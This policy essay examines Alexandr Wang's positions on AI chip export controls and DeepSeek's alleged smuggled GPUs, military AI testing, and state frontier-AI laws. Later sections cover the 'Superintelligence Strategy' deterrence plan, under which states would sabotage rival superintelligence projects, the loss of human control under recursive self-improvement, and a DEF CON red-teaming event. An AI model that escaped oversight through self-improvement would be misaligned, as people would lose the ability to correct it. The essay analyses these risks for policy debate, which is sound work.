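In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the department had not published the listing as of June 2026. Reuters' sources said the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Listing would require DeepSeek's American suppliers to get a license, which the government would probably refuse. The committee's reasons are not public, and they may have had more to do with DeepSeek's alleged help to China's military than with H100s.

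Nvidia's assurances became less credible in December 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted him with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion to China. Huang denied lying. He was not talking about DeepSeek, but if Nvidia missed large-scale smuggling, it could also have missed any part DeepSeek played in it.

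SemiAnalysis now thinks the smuggling is enormous. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. By a rough calculation, 50,000 H100s and their servers would draw about 70 megawatts, or a twentieth of that. The public part of the evidence is a mismatch in customs records. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so the gap suggests that the servers travel through other countries.

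The category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, a price Nanos and colleagues think only AI systems could explain. That price rose sharply in 2026, so the data are weak evidence about January 2025.

Wang was probably right that DeepSeek had H100s it could not discuss. Nothing public supports his figure of 50,000.

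### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

Many people concluded in January 2025 that the export controls were pointless if a Chinese lab could match o1 despite them. Some went further and argued that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient and given China a reason to build its own chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, encouraged that view. He told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that breakthroughs by Huawei and its partners had eased his worries about chip supply, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

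Defenders of the controls answered that DeepSeek had built its models largely with chips bought before the rules covered them. Fortune (2025) made this point about the A100s, and Patel and colleagues called the lag in the controls "the key" to how DeepSeek assembled so many GPUs. R1 was a poor test of the stricter October 2023 rules because a lab could still be using chips it bought before then.

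Patel and colleagues also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was less unusual than it looked. They cited estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a quarter each year. V3 beat GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released that model seven months earlier. On this view, the controls would hurt more at the frontier, where labs use the computing they save for bigger models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek made export controls more important, NBC DFW reported. Amodei had a commercial interest, since the controls hold back his Chinese competitors. Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET said that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*).

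Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. They failed if the aim was to stop China from building a model as good as o1, but one good model is little evidence that they failed to slow China down or limit how much computing its companies can use. CSIS took the more modest view that controls could slow and disrupt, but not stop, Chinese efforts to replace Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

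If Wang's claim is true and DeepSeek had 50,000 smuggled H100s, the United States was failing to keep its best chips out of China, and R1 does not show that China can do without them.

His prediction that the controls would limit DeepSeek is just as hard to judge. The best Chinese models were only about three months behind in December 2026, so the controls had not opened a wide gap. But so many chips got past the controls that nobody knows how wide the gap would have been if enforcement had been strong.

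### Wang's change of emphasis

In 2023 Wang advised being "extremely careful and vigilant" about export controls. At Davos he treated them as a real constraint on China. In May 2025 Allen interviewed him at CSIS and recalled that he had taken "a pretty strong position" in the past. Wang called the subject complicated and did not ask for tighter or looser rules.

He now said that Chinese labs had matched American models with "many fewer computational resources". This does not strictly contradict his January claim, because the largest American companies had far more than 50,000 chips. But at Davos he had attributed DeepSeek's success to hidden chips, while at CSIS he credited algorithms and data. He thought Americans had "simplified the problem too much" by assuming that whoever had the most computing power would win. Wang was right that chips alone do not decide the contest, though his company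 sells data and so stood to benefit from a greater emphasis on it.

He also questioned how much leverage the controls still gave Washington. Citing a SemiAnalysis study, he said a new Huawei system had about twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading system and used five times the electricity. It therefore needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computation, which Wang called "almost a perfect trade" for a country that builds power plants so quickly. The argument works only if Huawei can make enough chips. More electricity does not help it do that, and the United States also restricts chipmaking tools.

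### Chip policy in late 2026

The Trump administration loosened the export rules before it tightened them. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. In January 2026 it approved limited sales of the H200 to China, with conditions meant to keep the chips from military users. The H200 is better than the H100, which Wang had said DeepSeek owned but could not admit to owning.

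The mood changed in November 2026 with a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. Huang told senators that Nvidia grew suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

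A new Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its two main changes for chip sales:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.
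- Exporters also need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

The department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the US restrictions were already reducing Chinese labs' access to chips, while giving Beijing more reason to develop its own. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, cited a CNBC report that the restrictions could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington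 would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

Nanos and colleagues pointed out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Congress is considering more legislation, which could close this gap.

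## What Wang said on regulation and safety

Export controls limit what foreigners can do with American chips. Wang's main safeguard for AI that Americans build and use themselves was test and evaluation, the third of his proposals to the House subcommittee in 2023.

### Testing as the guardrail

Wang proposed testing as the way to enforce the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, which Slotkin listed as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. She commended the department for writing them but called them "real top-level stuff". According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, Wang wanted testing to be a standard part of procurement for all military AI, from weapons to office software.

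Some of these principles are easier to test than others. An engineer can measure how often a system mistakes a bus for a tank and check that an operator can shut it down. Whether the department uses the system responsibly depends mostly on who decides to use it and who is accountable for the result.

Gaetz asked Wang what the core principles of a testing regime would be. Apart from a thank-you, Wang's written reply was one sentence, in which he promised to work on a "comprehensive, risk-based, test and evaluation framework". He did not say what score a system would need to pass, or who could stop its deployment if it failed.

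"Risk-based" means that systems that could do more harm face stricter tests. Congressional testimony posted by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of medical diagnostics, which should face stricter testing than software that recommends films. Kratsios, the former Scale executive, pointed out in his own testimony that the White House had already issued guidance telling agencies to regulate AI this way.

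In May 2025, Wang explained at CSIS how AI models are tested. Testers build many scenarios, each with a task the model should complete, and count how often it succeeds. A scenario might be a simple math question or a harder legal review in which the model has to search the internet and read a client's files. Once the model is in use, engineers monitor it for anomalies, because it will encounter situations the tests didn't cover.

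Wang spoke of running a model through a million simulated environments. If a model passed a million independent scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate in similar scenarios would probably be below about three in a million. That gives little assurance about scenarios the testers left out, and in a war the enemy will look for them. Monitoring helps only after something has gone wrong.

Mahmoudian was clearer than Wang about human oversight. She told the subcommittee that AI should supply information for lethal decisions, but people should make them. Wang described Scale's military software as assistive. By 2025 he wanted AI agents to move many government processes from "human is the loop to human is on the loop", so that people would supervise work they used to do. He was talking about government services, not weapons. Even in those services, a supervisor who approves hundreds of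 decisions an hour may provide little oversight.

### Federal rules and state laws

In the fifth step of the January 2025 letter, on Scale AI's website, Wang extended his argument from the military to the whole economy. He asked for rules specific to each sector and use, and for tests of frontier models (the most capable ones) to catch "unforeseen risks". Under his proposal, agency heads would look for gaps in existing rules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write testing standards.

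Rules by sector make sense for many harms, since a medical regulator knows more about misdiagnosis than a new AI agency would. But a general-purpose model does not belong to a sector until somebody uses it in one, which is presumably why Wang wanted frontier models tested as well. He did not say whether those tests would be mandatory or whether a company could release a model that failed. NIST could not require the tests or block a release by itself, because it writes standards but does not enforce them.

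In April 2025, Wang defended the sector approach to the House Energy and Commerce Committee by comparing AI to a laptop. People can use a laptop for research or for hacking, he argued, and the government punishes the hacking instead of regulating the laptop. This approach works well for misuse but less well for a flaw in the model itself, which every bank and hospital using the model inherits and only the developer can fix. The government also regulates some hardware regardless of what the buyer intends to do with it, including some Nvidia chips whose sale to China it restricts.

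Wang's April recommendations did not include the request to test frontier models, but they added a call for "one single federal AI governance standard". He said that states had introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, with inconsistent definitions and different ways of proving compliance. Those differences are a real cost to companies. But he did not say whether the federal standard should override stricter state laws or what it should require, so it could be tougher than California's or require almost nothing.

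Wang wanted NIST to spread American measurement methods abroad through an international network of AI safety institutes that excluded China. He told CSIS that people wrongly saw the institutes as "cells of doomers", when they were becoming bodies that test AI and set standards. He argued for American leadership of the network partly on safety grounds, but he dwelt more on how it would help sell American technology and spread democratic values.

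Wang supported testing AI in both 2023 and 2025, but it became less central to his argument. In 2023 he treated testing as the condition for using AI. At CSIS in 2025 he still called it a prerequisite for adopting AI widely, but when Allen asked what he wanted from the AI Action Plan, he named data, energy, government adoption and the workforce rather than testing.

### From "ill-defined" to two to four years

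Khanna told the 2023 hearing that Elon Musk expected AGI in five to six years. Wang replied that AGI was "an ill-defined concept", that current models struggled even with basic math, and that predictions about timelines were often a way to distract from more important questions.

Eighteen months later, in the CNBC interview transcribed by GoTranscript, Wang predicted that AGI was two to four years away, or between early 2027 and early 2029. Musk's estimate, which Wang had dismissed, had pointed to 2028 or 2029, so Wang's own range began earlier.

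He also defined the term as AI that can use a computer and its tools as a person does, and so work as a very capable remote worker. This partly answers his own objection, because an employer can check whether a system does a job. But the definition doesn't specify whether the system must be able to do one remote job or nearly all of them.

Wang gave the forecast while arguing that revenue from language models could grow from $10–20 billion to a trillion dollars, which would have greatly benefited Scale. But he also had evidence for changing his mind. At CSIS, he recalled that he and other researchers had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to beat the best competitive programmers and mathematicians, and that it took less than ten.

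### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, between the letter and the April hearing, Wang co-authored a much stranger set of proposals with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what governments should do about AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It rejects leaving the matter to companies, imposing a moratorium, and having one country try to build such AI first and keep a monopoly.

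Their own strategy has three parts. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from using superintelligence to dominate the others. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous chips and models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use them to make viruses or attack computer networks. Competitiveness, the part closest to Wang's letter, means using AI to strengthen the economy and the military.

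The deterrence part of AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts from the premise that a state building superintelligence can overpower its rivals if it keeps control of it and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, perhaps by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to try.

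MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The paper's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next.

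Hendrycks and Khoja were answering several critics, in a magazine that Hendrycks edits:

- Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were only months apart. The reply was that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.
- David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections say months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines.
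- Jason Ross Arnold worried that states cannot see each other's progress well, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state might attack on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja said that any race to superintelligence carries these risks, with or without MAIM.

The last reply is only partly right. A race would be dangerous anyway, but a government that announces a policy of sabotage also gives its rivals a reason to hide their data centers or strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like escalation. That is awkward to combine with nonproliferation, because labs would need security that could stop criminals but not Chinese or American intelligence.

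Rehman and colleagues had a better objection. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. A government that values success at 20 times what it would lose by failing should go ahead unless it expects sabotage to work more than 95 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage would escalate, that protecting against it would slow the project down, and that persisting would show hostile intent. These consequences make trying less attractive, but whether they would deter a government depends on how much it thinks superintelligence is worth, and Wang had been telling governments that it might be worth a great deal.

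Strictly speaking, someone can believe in MAIM and also want to "win the AI war." The letter was about adopting AI and never mentioned superintelligence, and a country can try to have the best AI in its factories and armed forces without racing for a system that would leave its rivals helpless. The paper's conclusion rejects a race to superintelligence on these grounds.

But the strategy works only if Beijing believes that Washington will stop short of dominance, and Wang's other statements that spring gave it little reason to believe that. He titled the first section of his April recommendations "Dominate", and in May he described the stakes as military and economic dominance, possibly winner-take-all. He also wanted to exclude China from the network of safety institutes, although the stable version of MAIM needs inspections and talks about red lines. In 2023, when Gaetz relayed Musk's view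 that China shared an American interest in keeping AI from taking over, Wang said it would be "a stretch" to call the two countries a team on the issue, though MAIM doesn't require them to be one.

The paper is also hard to reconcile with the laptop analogy. Wang told Congress to regulate how people use AI a month after he signed the paper, which describes dangers that can arise while a company is still developing AI. The paper also supports mandatory government testing, a stronger measure than anything he asked the committee for.

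### Scale's record and its interest

Scale had done some of this testing in public. In 2023 the White House backed an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where visitors used Scale's evaluation platform to try to make chatbots misbehave. Wang cited the event in his July testimony, a month before it took place. That September, Scale joined the second group of companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments, which included testing models before release and sharing information about risks. Signing required little of Scale, because the commitments had no enforcement and the company mostly worked on other companies' models.

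On the day of the CNBC interview, Scale and the Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of the hardest questions that professors could devise from their own research. Wang said no model scored above 10 percent. The exam is useful for tracking progress in models' knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't measure whether they are safe. A model that does very well on the biology questions may need more safeguards. The other evaluations Wang described to CNBC also mostly measured abilities, such as coding, math and tool use.

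Allen said at CSIS that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale in February 2025 as its first outside evaluator of AI models. He asked what the partnership involved and how it was going. Wang replied with a general argument for testing.

Scale sells the testing that Wang recommended, so it would gain customers if the government required more of it. That is a weak reason to reject the recommendation, because buyers usually can't see how often an AI system fails, sellers have reasons not to investigate failures closely, and military mistakes may harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Mahmoudian also wanted proper evaluation, though her employer, DataRobot, sold AI to the Pentagon too.

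The conflict of interest matters more for who does the testing. Wang told CSIS that Scale was helping the CDAO develop a framework for testing AI, and in the same conversation he described Thunderforge, the military planning system Scale was building from AI agents. A company that sells systems to the DoD should not have much influence over the tests those systems must pass. Scale's independence became harder to defend in June 2025, when Meta bought 49 percent of the company and hired Wang. Meta develops frontier models, and its rivals would have good reason not to want Scale examining theirs.

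### The law in late 2026

Congress was still arguing over AI bills in late 2026, but states had already passed their own laws. Three of these apply to the largest developers of frontier models.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
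| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

All three laws regulate the developer rather than the use, which is not what Wang asked for. In his analogy, they regulate the laptop maker. They also support his complaint about inconsistency, since the same incident could have a 15-day deadline in California and a 72-hour deadline in New York.

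The practical burden looks smaller than you would expect from his figure of 700 bills. Most bills never become law, and these three cover only a few very large companies. The Paypers, a trade outlet, reports that New York's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. A company that size can write one framework and meet the shortest deadline everywhere.

Illinois comes closest to Wang's idea of outside checking, with an audit requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any state. The audit covers a company's safety practices rather than testing its model, but someone other than the developer conducts it. The requirement also goes further than the fifth step of Wang's letter, in which he asked NIST for standards without saying that anyone had to meet them.

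### Wang at Meta

Wang now helps run one of the companies that these laws cover. In September 2026 he called alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) central to the promise that AI will benefit everyone, according to 格隆汇's *Meta首席AI官：AI能力加速发展，行业需审慎前行* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The same week, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) presented this as rejecting calls for AI companies to slow down together.

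Wang went further on 22 November, in an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician who had announced two days earlier that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported that Wang also cited two years of advances in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents.

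Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He and his coauthors had proposed this process as a red line in 2025. Wang also criticized people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable, and said that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

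The warning is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's position. If recursive self-improvement is as dangerous as Wang wrote, a company that holds back protects nobody unless its competitors hold back too. Within hours, lawmakers in Washington were quoting the essay in support of a ban on superintelligence, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026). Wang and his coauthors had rejected a moratorium the year before.
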